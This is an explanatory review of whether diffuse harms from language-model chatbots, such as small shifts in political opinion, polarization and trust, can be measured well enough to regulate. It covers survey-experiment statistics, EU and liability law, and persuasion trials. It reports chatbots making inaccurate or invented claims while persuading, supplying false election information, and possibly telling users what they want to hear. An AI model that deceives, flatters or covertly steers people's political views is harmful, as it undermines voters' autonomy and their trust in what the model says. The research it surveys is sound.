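# Can diffuse societal harms from language models be measured well enough to regulate?

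## What are diffuse harms, and what would a regulator need to know about them?

Large language models learn patterns from large amounts of text and write new text in reply to a request. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which hundreds of millions of people use to look things up, draft letters and talk through questions of politics, health or money. Governments have begun to regulate the models and their providers, the companies that offer them to the public. An inspector or a court can often identify a specific harm, such as instructions for a weapon, a leaked medical record or a lie about a named person. Researchers and officials also worry about effects too small to notice in a single conversation, such as a slight change in someone's opinion or a little less trust in the courts. These effects might still matter if they recur across a whole population. Whether anyone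 can measure them well enough to regulate them is partly a statistical and partly a legal question.

A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people. It is visible only in aggregate and cannot be traced to a single reply from the model or a single victim.

### Harms with and without a victim

*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) observes that Western ideas of harm usually start from one act that hurts one person at one moment. Defamation, the legal wrong of publishing damaging falsehoods about someone, is an example. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit against Google over its former chatbot, Bard. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault and tied him to a white supremacist.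 The ruling does not find Google liable. Although the technology is new, the judge held that ordinary defamation precedents govern the opening stages of the case. The case has a named plaintiff, specific statements that a court can compare with the facts, and one company that ran the system.

A Munich court treated AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

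Suppose a country of 50 million adults is about to vote on whether to cap rents. About 20 million of them use the same chatbot, and 2 million ask it about the cap. Its answers are accurate and polite and give both sides, but they put the case against a cap first a little more often than the case in favour. Training produced this tendency unintentionally. A tenant who asks about the cap may end up slightly less supportive of it than she would otherwise have been. She has no grounds to sue, and she could not distinguish the chatbot's effect on her view from that of a news item or a chat with a neighbour.

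It is not obvious who, if anyone, has been harmed here. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts AI harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, collective harm is the sum of these harms across a group, and societal harm sets back an interest that everyone shares, including people who never used the system. The tenant's loss may be close to zero, and so may the total across the 2 million people who asked, but all 50 million adults share an interest in a fair vote. Tan, in a 2023 post on a London School of Economics blog, describes society as a network in which individual and collective harms affect the dots and societal harm affects the lines between them. A diffuse harm can be collective, societal or both.

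Smuha explains that such harms seldom reach a court because people may not notice the effect or be able to prove its cause (the "knowledge gap problem"). Even those who notice may lose too little to justify a legal challenge (the "threshold problem"). Smuha models a remedy on environmental law, because one discharge into a river may also be nearly harmless while thousands are not, and the damage may appear years later. The analogy is imperfect, Smuha acknowledges, because air pollution is far easier to measure than damage to democracy or the rule of law.

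Officials have described the same build-up in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). It argues that design features that are individually lawful and minor may, over millions of users and long periods, change how a population forms its preferences. Its author, Heidi Lund, explained in an interview with Kommerskollegium that European rules require individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, and that gradual effects on a population provide none of these. The analysis is firmer about this legal gap than about the size of the problem. A footnote acknowledges that scholars still dispute the magnitude of some of its main examples, including filter bubbles.

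### Why checking answers one at a time can miss it

Developers commonly test a model by sending it prompts and grading the replies, for instance for toxic language, bias, or whether the model refused a dangerous request. *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that good results on such tests leave out "sociopolitical" risks, which arise "from widespread deployment rather than individual outputs". In a February preprint, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write that one toxic reply is a fault a developer can fix in the model, whereas a million coherent, rule-abiding comments on a draft regulation can overwhelm the agency that has to read them, even though no single comment is at fault. They add that conversations with a chatbot are private. When a newspaper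 prints something false, its rivals can publicly correct it, but a slant that each user encounters alone gets no comparable challenge.

The rent chatbot would pass a test that graded each answer separately. Suppose it opens with the case against the cap 55% of the time and with the case in favour 45% of the time. Either order is reasonable in a single answer. Reading 100 answers would barely help a grader detect the slant, because an even-handed chatbot would open with the case against the cap in 55 or more of them nearly one time in five by chance. With about 800 answers, the grader would have roughly a four in five chance of telling the slant from luck.

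Output tests can therefore be of some use against diffuse harms, if someone runs them in bulk and knows which slant to look for. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from a month later, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) concede more than the February text did. They say that safeguards on the model can reduce the individual harms that feed the larger ones, and that some societal risks stem from the methods developers use to make models safe and agreeable. But these tests measure slant in the text, and no number of answers can show a grader what the tenant thought afterwards. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) makes this its main division, separating what evaluators can test in a system by itself from what they can examine only among people, and it found no official standard for evaluating such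 impacts.

### The statistics of a small effect

The chatbot moved opinion on rents if its users' views now differ from what they would have been had its answers been balanced. Statisticians call that hypothetical alternative the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it.

Comparing users with non-users is a poor way to measure the chatbot's effect on opinion. Users may be younger, live in cities and rent their homes, and would differ from non-users on rent caps even if the chatbot did not exist. Random assignment addresses this problem. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 people, and a computer gives each person an equal chance of talking to the slanted chatbot (the treatment group) or a balanced one (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will have about the same mix of tenants and landlords, so the control group can stand in for the counterfactual.

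The control group's task determines what the experiment measures. If the control group talks to a balanced chatbot, the experiment isolates the effect of the slant. If it uses a search engine or reads nothing, the experiment measures the effect of using the slanted chatbot at all. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a regulator who wants to know about the slant learns little from an experiment whose control group read nothing.

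The treatment effect is the difference between an outcome with an exposure and the same outcome without it, averaged over a group. Suppose everyone rates the rent cap from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), and the average is 54 in the treatment group and 55 in the control group. The treatment effect is 54 − 55 = −1, a shift of one percentage point in mean agreement. Researchers also use "percentage point" for a different quantity, the change in the share of people who hold a view, as when opposition to the cap rises from 45% to 46%. A one-point fall in the mean could come from everyone's rating falling by one point, or from one person in fifty lowering their rating by fifty points while the rest stay the same, and these would have quite different consequences for a vote.

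Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the SD of the rent ratings is 25 points, a one-point shift is an effect of 0.04 SD. Researchers can then compare it with an effect measured on a seven-point scale, but the conversion doesn't show whether the effect matters.

The average effect can also be zero even when opinions have changed. If the chatbot made supporters of the cap one point warmer towards it and an equal number of opponents one point cooler, the treatment effect would be zero, but the two groups would be further apart. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think it plausible both that models shift all users towards the model's own leanings and that they strengthen whatever each user already believed, and they think it is hard to predict which effect will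 dominate.

Chance also affects the result, because another 2,000 people would have given slightly different averages. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If they repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. For two groups of n people each, the interval extends about 1.96 × SD × √(2/n) on either side of the estimate. With 1,000 people per group and an SD of 25, that is 2.2 points, so the estimate of −1 has an interval from −3.2 to +1.2. The data are consistent with a fall of three points, no effect, or a small rise. With 10,000 people per group, the same estimate would have an interval from −1.7 to −0.3, which excludes zero.

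Detecting small effects therefore takes many participants, because halving the width of the interval requires four times as many people. Questioning participants before as well as after the conversation reduces the number needed, because researchers can then account for much of the initial variation between them. When a small study finds "no significant effect", there may still be an effect that it had too few participants to detect. The interval also accounts only for chance error. If the volunteers are unlike ordinary users, or pay more attention because they know they are in a study, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for those differences.

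### Four things a regulator may need to know

Suppose complaints about the rent chatbot reach a regulator. There are four separate things to find out.

- Existence: do the answers move opinion at all? A large enough experiment could settle this.
- Size: how far do they move opinion across the population? A one-point effect on the 2 million people who asked comes to 0.04 points when averaged over 50 million adults. If instead one asker in a hundred changed sides, that is 20,000 people, enough to reverse a referendum with a margin under 40,000 votes, provided they all vote and the change lasts until polling day.
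- Cause: who is responsible for a change that has already happened? If support for the cap fell by three points in a year, newspapers, landlords' advertising and rival chatbots may all have had a part in it.
- Seriousness: is the effect bad enough to act on? Tenants' groups might see improper influence on a vote where some economists see better-informed voters.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists difficulty in perceiving harm, cumulative effects and unclear responsibility among the sources of such risks. These correspond roughly to three of the four things a regulator needs to know, which are whether a harm exists, how large it is, what causes it and how serious it is. Knowing one does not establish the others. An experiment can show that a particular chatbot shifts opinions about rents in a laboratory, but its effect on the country remains unknown because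 only the company knows how many people ask it about them. No experiment can settle how serious the harm is, because that depends on a standard someone has to choose.

The kind of law determines how many of the four a regulator needs. A duty to assess risk, such as the one the European Union places on certain large providers, requires the least at the outset. The company must investigate if there is a plausible way for the slant to affect the vote, and it pays for the investigation. The regulator needs to know how serious the harm is later, when it decides whether the company's countermeasures are good enough.

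To ban a harm above a threshold, a regulator needs an estimate of its size, evidence that the particular product causes it, and a limit that lawmakers set in advance. The regulator also needs a rule for cases where the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the limit was exceeded. Suppose the law forbids any slant that shifts opinion by more than one point, and the best experiment gives an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. Because the effect could be above or below the limit, the outcome depends on whether the company or the regulator has the burden of proof.

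Liability for damage is the most demanding, because a court has to connect the company with a particular claimant's loss, and a treatment effect is an average over a group. Suppose 45 in 100 askers would have opposed the cap anyway, and 46 in 100 oppose it after using the chatbot. If the chatbot moved nobody the other way, the chance that it changed any given opponent's mind is 1 in 46. A court that asks whether the chatbot more probably than not changed this person's mind would reject every claim, even though 20,000 people did change sides.

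*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why liability can fail to deter diffuse harms. In the model, a company spends x on care, and an accident then occurs with probability p(x) and does harm h. Society is best off when the company minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability, the company instead minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance that anyone sues and y is what the company can pay. Shavell notes that q may be low when a harm is hard to trace or highly dispersed. The company's incentive to take care approaches zero as q does, and below some value of q, regulation alone works best.

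That is partly an argument for regulating diffuse harms, but Shavell's regulator needs to know the average harm, E(h), to set the standard of care, s, by minimising s + p(s)E(h). The basic model assumes that the regulator knows how harm is distributed across companies. For the rent chatbot, E(h) is unknown. The model also concerns accidents, which are easier to notice than diffuse harms. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), lists differences in knowledge between authorities and private parties as one of four considerations that should decide between liability and regulation. With a diffuse harm, neither party may know much. The company has the usage records, but it has no estimate of the effect unless it has run an experiment.

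## When does a change in opinion, polarization or trust count as a harm?

Researchers infer opinion, polarization and trust from survey answers because they cannot observe these directly. The choice of survey question can determine whether a chatbot appears to have caused harm, done good or had no effect.

### How researchers turn attitudes into numbers

Researchers usually measure opinions on scales like the 0–100 rating of the rent cap. To measure trust, they ask how much people trust a source, from "not at all" to "very much", and report the share who choose one of the higher answers.

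Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which 0 is very cold and 100 very warm. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found an average gap of 47.5 points between American participants' ratings of their own party and the opposing party before the experiment began. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. So does someone who gives them 50 and 0, although this person feels 30 points colder towards each party.

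Issue polarization is how far apart people's positions on policy are. Researchers may measure it by the standard deviation of everyone's answers, the distance between the average supporter of each party, or people's distance from the middle of the scale. These measures can give different results. If everyone in a town rates a rent cap at 40 and later at 38, on a scale with a midpoint of 50, they have moved further from the midpoint but no further from each other, so only the third measure rises.

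An average shift is also a poor measure of polarization. Suppose the slanted rent chatbot reaches two towns, Ashby and Milton. In each town, half the adults support the cap and rate it at 70, and half oppose it and rate it at 40. The chatbot sways only the supporters in Ashby and only the opponents in Milton.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns before | 70 | 40 | 55 | 30 |
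| Ashby after | 66 | 40 | 53 | 26 |
| Milton after | 70 | 36 | 53 | 34 |

The average falls by two points in both towns, but polarization falls in Ashby and rises in Milton. A regulator who tracked only polarization would conclude that the slant had helped Ashby.

### Conversations that reduce animosity

Several experiments from 2026 used feeling thermometers and similar ratings to test whether chatbots can make political opponents dislike each other less. Kim and colleagues asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and state their position. Each participant then discussed the issue with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them. In the comparison group, the chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party and agreed.

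In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,960 people in total. In most of them, participants spent five or ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party, while the main control group debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or by writing an essay alone.

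| Conversation | Outcome | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: chatbot from the other party agrees | Warmth towards own party minus warmth towards the other | −5.3 points | No detectable effect after at least four weeks |
| Kim and colleagues: chatbot from own party disagrees | As above | −3.1 points | No detectable effect after at least four weeks |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues: Democrats talk to a "Republican" chatbot | Warmth towards Republicans | +9.8 points | +1.0 point after a week (95% interval −0.4 to +2.5) |
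| Zhu and colleagues: people defend their own view against a chatbot | Difference between ratings of the two sides | −0.27 to −0.34 SD | Reduction gone two weeks later, when the topic was new |

These effects are not directly comparable. The 9.8 points measure warmth towards one party, and the 5.3 points measure the gap in warmth between two parties. The study in the bottom row compares participants before and after the conversation, while the others use a control group. Kim and colleagues' comparison group talked to an agreeable ally, which may itself harden attitudes, so part of the 5.3 points could come from the gap widening in that group.

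Zhu and colleagues found no general advantage for chatbots over essays when they pooled all the versions. The test was weak because only 58 people wrote essays.

The effects mostly faded. Kim and colleagues treat their immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change, partly because people may answer differently just after a conversation. In the week-long study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, an alternative analysis based on participants' rank order suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. Both teams compare their immediate results with years of rising animosity in the United States. Lira Luttges and colleagues equate a 4.3-point rise in warmth, from a study of both parties, with reversing eight years of that rise in animosity. These comparisons make the chatbots' effects look larger than they are, because the national trend has lasted, while most of the chatbots' effect faded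 within a week or a month.

### Does the thermometer measure "civic discourse"?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A feeling thermometer would need construct validity for a regulator to use it as evidence of such effects, meaning that it would have to measure what the law refers to.

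*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how social scientists measure a contested concept. They first narrow it to an explicitly defined construct, then build an instrument to measure that construct. The choices at each step need defending. The paper's cautionary example is Perspective API, a tool that scores the toxicity of text. Researchers adopted it as a standard even though key assumptions at both steps had little support.

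With civic discourse, the trouble starts at the definition. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that the DSA lists systemic risks without giving a single definition of the term. It links the lack of detailed guidance on civic discourse to disagreement among member states about platforms' responsibilities for political speech. Others have filled the gap in different ways:

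- Platforms mostly treat civic discourse as a matter of election integrity and disinformation, according to Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review of their risk reports by two civil-society groups. The groups want a wider reading that includes pluralism, the marginalisation of minority voices and the chilling of speech. They found no polarization indicators or baseline figures in the reports.
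- Banim (2025), in *Very Large Online Platforms*, written for the peacebuilding organisation Build Up, proposes affective polarization as a measure of the risk, and holds that disagreement over issues is not necessarily a problem.
- The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in its second report on systemic risks, warns that the category is "not a catch-all" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial. Tolerating opposing views is, it says, an integral part of civic discourse. The report expressly offers no guidance on compliance.

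Even someone who accepts Banim's definition needs a different measure for chatbots. Banim's "polarization footprint" adds up three scores: how often people's feeds contain content such as negative stereotypes or dehumanising language, how rarely anyone challenges it in the comments, and how little users' feeds overlap. A private conversation with a chatbot has no comment thread and no shared accounts to follow, so the last two scores have no obvious counterpart.

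A thermometer at least works in both settings. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) describes two checks that apply to it. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with established measures of the same or similar things, and discriminant validity means that it differs from measures of dissimilar things.

The evidence on the first check is mixed. Lira Luttges and colleagues offered 1,069 people a choice between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes reflecting on their own death. Of those who had talked to the other-party chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. This suggests a willingness to engage that a feeling thermometer alone would not establish. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, however, people who defended their own view against a chatbot became less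 hostile to the other side, but their support for democratic norms fell relative to that of people who wrote essays. Although 44% of answers on the norms scale were already at the maximum and could only fall, the warmer feelings did not come with stronger support for democratic norms.

The discriminant check is harder to pass, because a fierce but lawful argument over rents could make each side feel colder toward the other without causing what the Board would call damage to civic discourse. Feeling thermometers measure hostility between political camps reasonably well, and such hostility may be one part of what the DSA protects against. But a regulator who used them to measure everything the DSA protects would be replacing the concept lawmakers chose with a different one.

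### Which direction is worse?

Even with a valid measure, people could disagree about which direction of change is harmful. Less polarization is not always an improvement, since a country whose citizens all agree to deny a minority the vote has no issue polarization on that question. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the own-party chatbot that disagreed lowered affective polarization mainly by making people like their own party less, by 2.3 points. Some would welcome weaker party loyalty, while others would consider it a loss because parties help organise democratic life.

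The same ambiguity affects content rules. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* quotes the EU report as accepting that over-moderation may also harm civic discourse. ISD's *Bridging policy and research under the DSA* (2026) proposes judging severity by scale, scope and remediability, using the unequal amplification of political content as its test case. These criteria help rank harms once someone has decided what counts as a harm. Researchers must choose a neutral or alternative baseline even to call amplification unequal.

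A change in a factual belief is easier to judge than a change in opinion on a rent cap, because the belief can be checked against a correct answer. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans to estimate each other's views on green consumption and compared the estimates with real answers. After participants spent ten minutes with a chatbot imitating a partisan, their estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The views the chatbots expressed were more extreme than those of real partisans, but closer to the truth than many participants' starting beliefs.

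### Deliberation as a standard

People who disagree about which way opinion should move might still agree on a fair procedure for changing minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes one such procedure, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts. They then ask the same questions again. The change in answers indicates how the public's views might change if people had time to consider the matter.

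Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 US participants and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They did not tell the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

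Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for the political proposals and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction, including the random variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice, so they don't measure net shifts in opinion. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

The average shifts on each proposal were positively associated with the average shifts in the polls. If there were no real relationship, an association at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for the chatbot ones. The travel group showed no such association. The six models, all since superseded, had very similar effects.

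Polarization fell in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations, though that rise was not clearly different from the control group's (p = 0.07). The distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may tell users what they want to hear.

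As a standard, deliberation has an advantage over asking officials which opinions people ought to hold. Participants meet arguments they would otherwise miss, and no party can know in advance that it will gain. Hewitt and colleagues concede that someone has to choose the experts and write the briefings, that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that old polls go out of date. A chatbot might also inform people better than the poll did, and it would be wrong to penalise it for that.

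The statistic adds another difficulty, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. The correlation would be the same if a chatbot left support for every proposal half a point lower than the poll did, or if it doubled every shift. A matching result also doesn't imply a matching process, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, since a chatbot could reach the poll's answer by lying.

They advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large divergences case by case, which seems the right use of the polls. If a deliberative poll on the rent cap raised support by three points while the chatbot lowered it by one, a regulator would have a reason to read the transcripts but not yet enough evidence to find harm.

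### Too much trust and too little

Whether a change in trust counts as a harm depends on how well people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, not on whether trust rises or falls. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions about voting correctly, someone who trusts it completely will believe 20 wrong answers, and someone who doesn't trust it at all will reject 80 correct ones.

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Across five public topics, the share who trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat ranged from 63.0% on elections to 70.8% on public services. Only 15.6% trusted it "very much" on elections, and 23.5% on public services. Respondents trusted chatbots less than experts or online search, but more than newspapers and television.

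Whether 63% is too high depends on how often chatbots are wrong about elections. In a submission quoted by the European Board for Digital Services, Democracy Reporting International said several chatbots had given inaccurate or invented information about candidates, procedures and eligibility to vote. Showing whether people's confidence was misplaced would require both a survey of trust and a test of the chatbots' answers.

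The survey also probably overstates trust in the wider population. Its participants volunteered through an online platform, and 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Regular users had three to five times the odds of trusting chatbots.

The survey is also too imprecise to reliably detect a change of one or two points if repeated a year later. Each person answered questions on only two of six topics, which leaves roughly 670 answers per topic and a margin of error of nearly four points either way.

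Trust in institutions raises the same problem. A fall in trust in the courts is a harm if a chatbot caused it by spreading invented stories about corrupt judges. If the stories are true, the public is better informed, but a survey would show the same fall.

### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

One chatbot could lower support for the rent cap by one point by describing what happened to housebuilding in cities with caps, and another could do so by inventing a study. The treatment effects would be identical. Drawing on philosophical work, Hewitt and colleagues say that influence that undermines people's autonomy works by deceiving them or bypassing their capacity to reason. They treat political bias as a different concern, and a chatbot can be biased without deceiving anyone.

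Checking transcripts for false claims would uncover some deception but would miss arguments the chatbot left out. Showing that influence bypassed reason is harder. Lira Luttges and colleagues used a language model to rate 4,012 conversations and found that the other-party chatbots differed from the control chatbots more in what they told people than in empathy or friendliness. On information that contradicted stereotypes, the other-party chatbots averaged 2.83 on a five-point scale, against 1.33 for the controls. This is consistent with people being persuaded by reasons, but the researchers did not vary information and friendliness independently. An experiment that did could show which of them influenced people.

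Researchers could also tell participants afterwards how the chatbot had tried to influence them, and ask whether they stood by their new opinion. People who changed their minds for reasons they endorse should mostly keep the change. Zhu and colleagues hid the purpose of their study until a final debriefing, which would be a good time to ask. Some people will defend a new opinion just to seem consistent, so the test is imperfect.

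Researchers could run a cleaner experiment on the rent chatbot, whose answers are accurate and give both sides. They could show everyone the same arguments and randomly vary only which side comes first. Any difference in support between the groups would then come from the order. Whether an effect of order counts as manipulation when nobody intended it depends on how manipulation is defined.

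## How much does one conversation change minds in a controlled experiment?

Most of what researchers know about chatbots and political opinion comes from survey experiments, randomised trials in which recruited participants answer questions before and after having a conversation or reading a message. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade participants, an instruction the rent chatbot did not have. Fewer experiments test whether a chatbot influences people without that instruction.

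### The standard design

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can turn people against a rent cap. They recruit volunteers through an online platform and pay each a fixed fee. Each person rates the cap from 0 to 100, and the researchers often average the answers to three similar questions. A computer then randomly assigns half the people to talk to a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the cap, and the other half to talk to one about something unrelated, such as travel. After about ten minutes, everyone answers the same questions again.

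Researchers gain precision by using the first ratings as well as the final ones, in a model such as

final rating = a + b × first rating + τ × T + error,

where T is 1 for people who met the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the rest, and τ is the treatment effect. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the unexplained spread shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.9, an SD of 25 points falls to about 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, the researchers would then need about 1,900 people per group instead of 9,800.

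These experiments usually count movement towards the chatbot's assigned position as positive, whichever position that is. An average effect of nine points therefore doesn't mean opinion moved nine points left or right. If half the chatbots argued for the cap and half against it, average support might not change.

### How far a persuasive chatbot moves people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, three UK experiments in which 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The researchers told 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 0–100 scale, relative to the control group. Those who initially disagreed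 moved 15.2 points.

Opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election. Voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* in Science News. The American experiment had over 2,000 participants, who talked with the chatbot for about six minutes. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* from AEI, an American think tank.

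Voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, which is one likely reason the American effect was smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about a candidate persuaded voters more when they knew less about that candidate. Many people have barely considered the rent cap, so it may be more like the 707 issues than a presidential race.

A third set of trials produced figures that look much larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues: a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper state-college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first of its two experiments, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points and opposition to the minimum wage by 13.6. These are changes in the share of people holding a view,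 whereas the 9.4 points above are a change in mean agreement. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counts in full towards the share but moves only one step on a five-step scale.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials varied the chatbots as well as the topics, so they show which chatbot features mattered. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and the trend across models implied that ten times as much computing power in training would move people another 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text, could matter more. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version, probably of equal size, moved them 11.8.

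The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two freely available models, but only 0.6 points on average to the effect of leading commercial ones. Training the freely available models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference to persuasion.

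Prompting also affected how persuasive the models were. Instructing them to use facts and evidence produced a 10.6-point effect, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, details such as age and party. This personalisation, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6).

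Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when GPT-4o was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more.

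Checking claims for accuracy would not catch every misleading argument. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission. In the *Nature* study, the chatbots arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for Harris. Vargiu and Nai warn that such uneven errors can spread even when researchers tell the models to stay truthful (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

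A later experiment, in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), tested whether the volume of information was responsible. It slowed some chatbots to the pace of a skilled human debater, with about 50 words per message and a wait of about 92 seconds. Unrestricted chatbots replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Because the restriction changed speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

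Chen and colleagues found no general advantage for factual arguments. Their first experiment used the same instructions as the 2025 trials, and their second again compared factual with plain instructions. In the second, factual instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A regulator therefore could not assume that limiting the number of claims in an answer would make every model less persuasive.

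Findings also differ on whether conversation itself adds anything. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* trials, a conversation moved people about three points more than a 200-word message from the same model, though the message alone moved them by six or seven points. The *Science* trials are the better guide because they were much larger.

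### Compared with people and campaign advertisements

A chatbot's influence is easier to judge against that of people who already try to persuade voters. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 trials covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot. In three of the four experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions, and a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

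| Human persuaders | Shift in mean agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

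All the humans except the random online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In coaching, they practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They still lost to the unrestricted chatbot, but drew with the slowed-down one (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

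Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. These switches from opposition to support partly address a concern in the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the *Nature* study, where a referee pointed out that a committed supporter who drops from 100 to 98 has changed their view very little.

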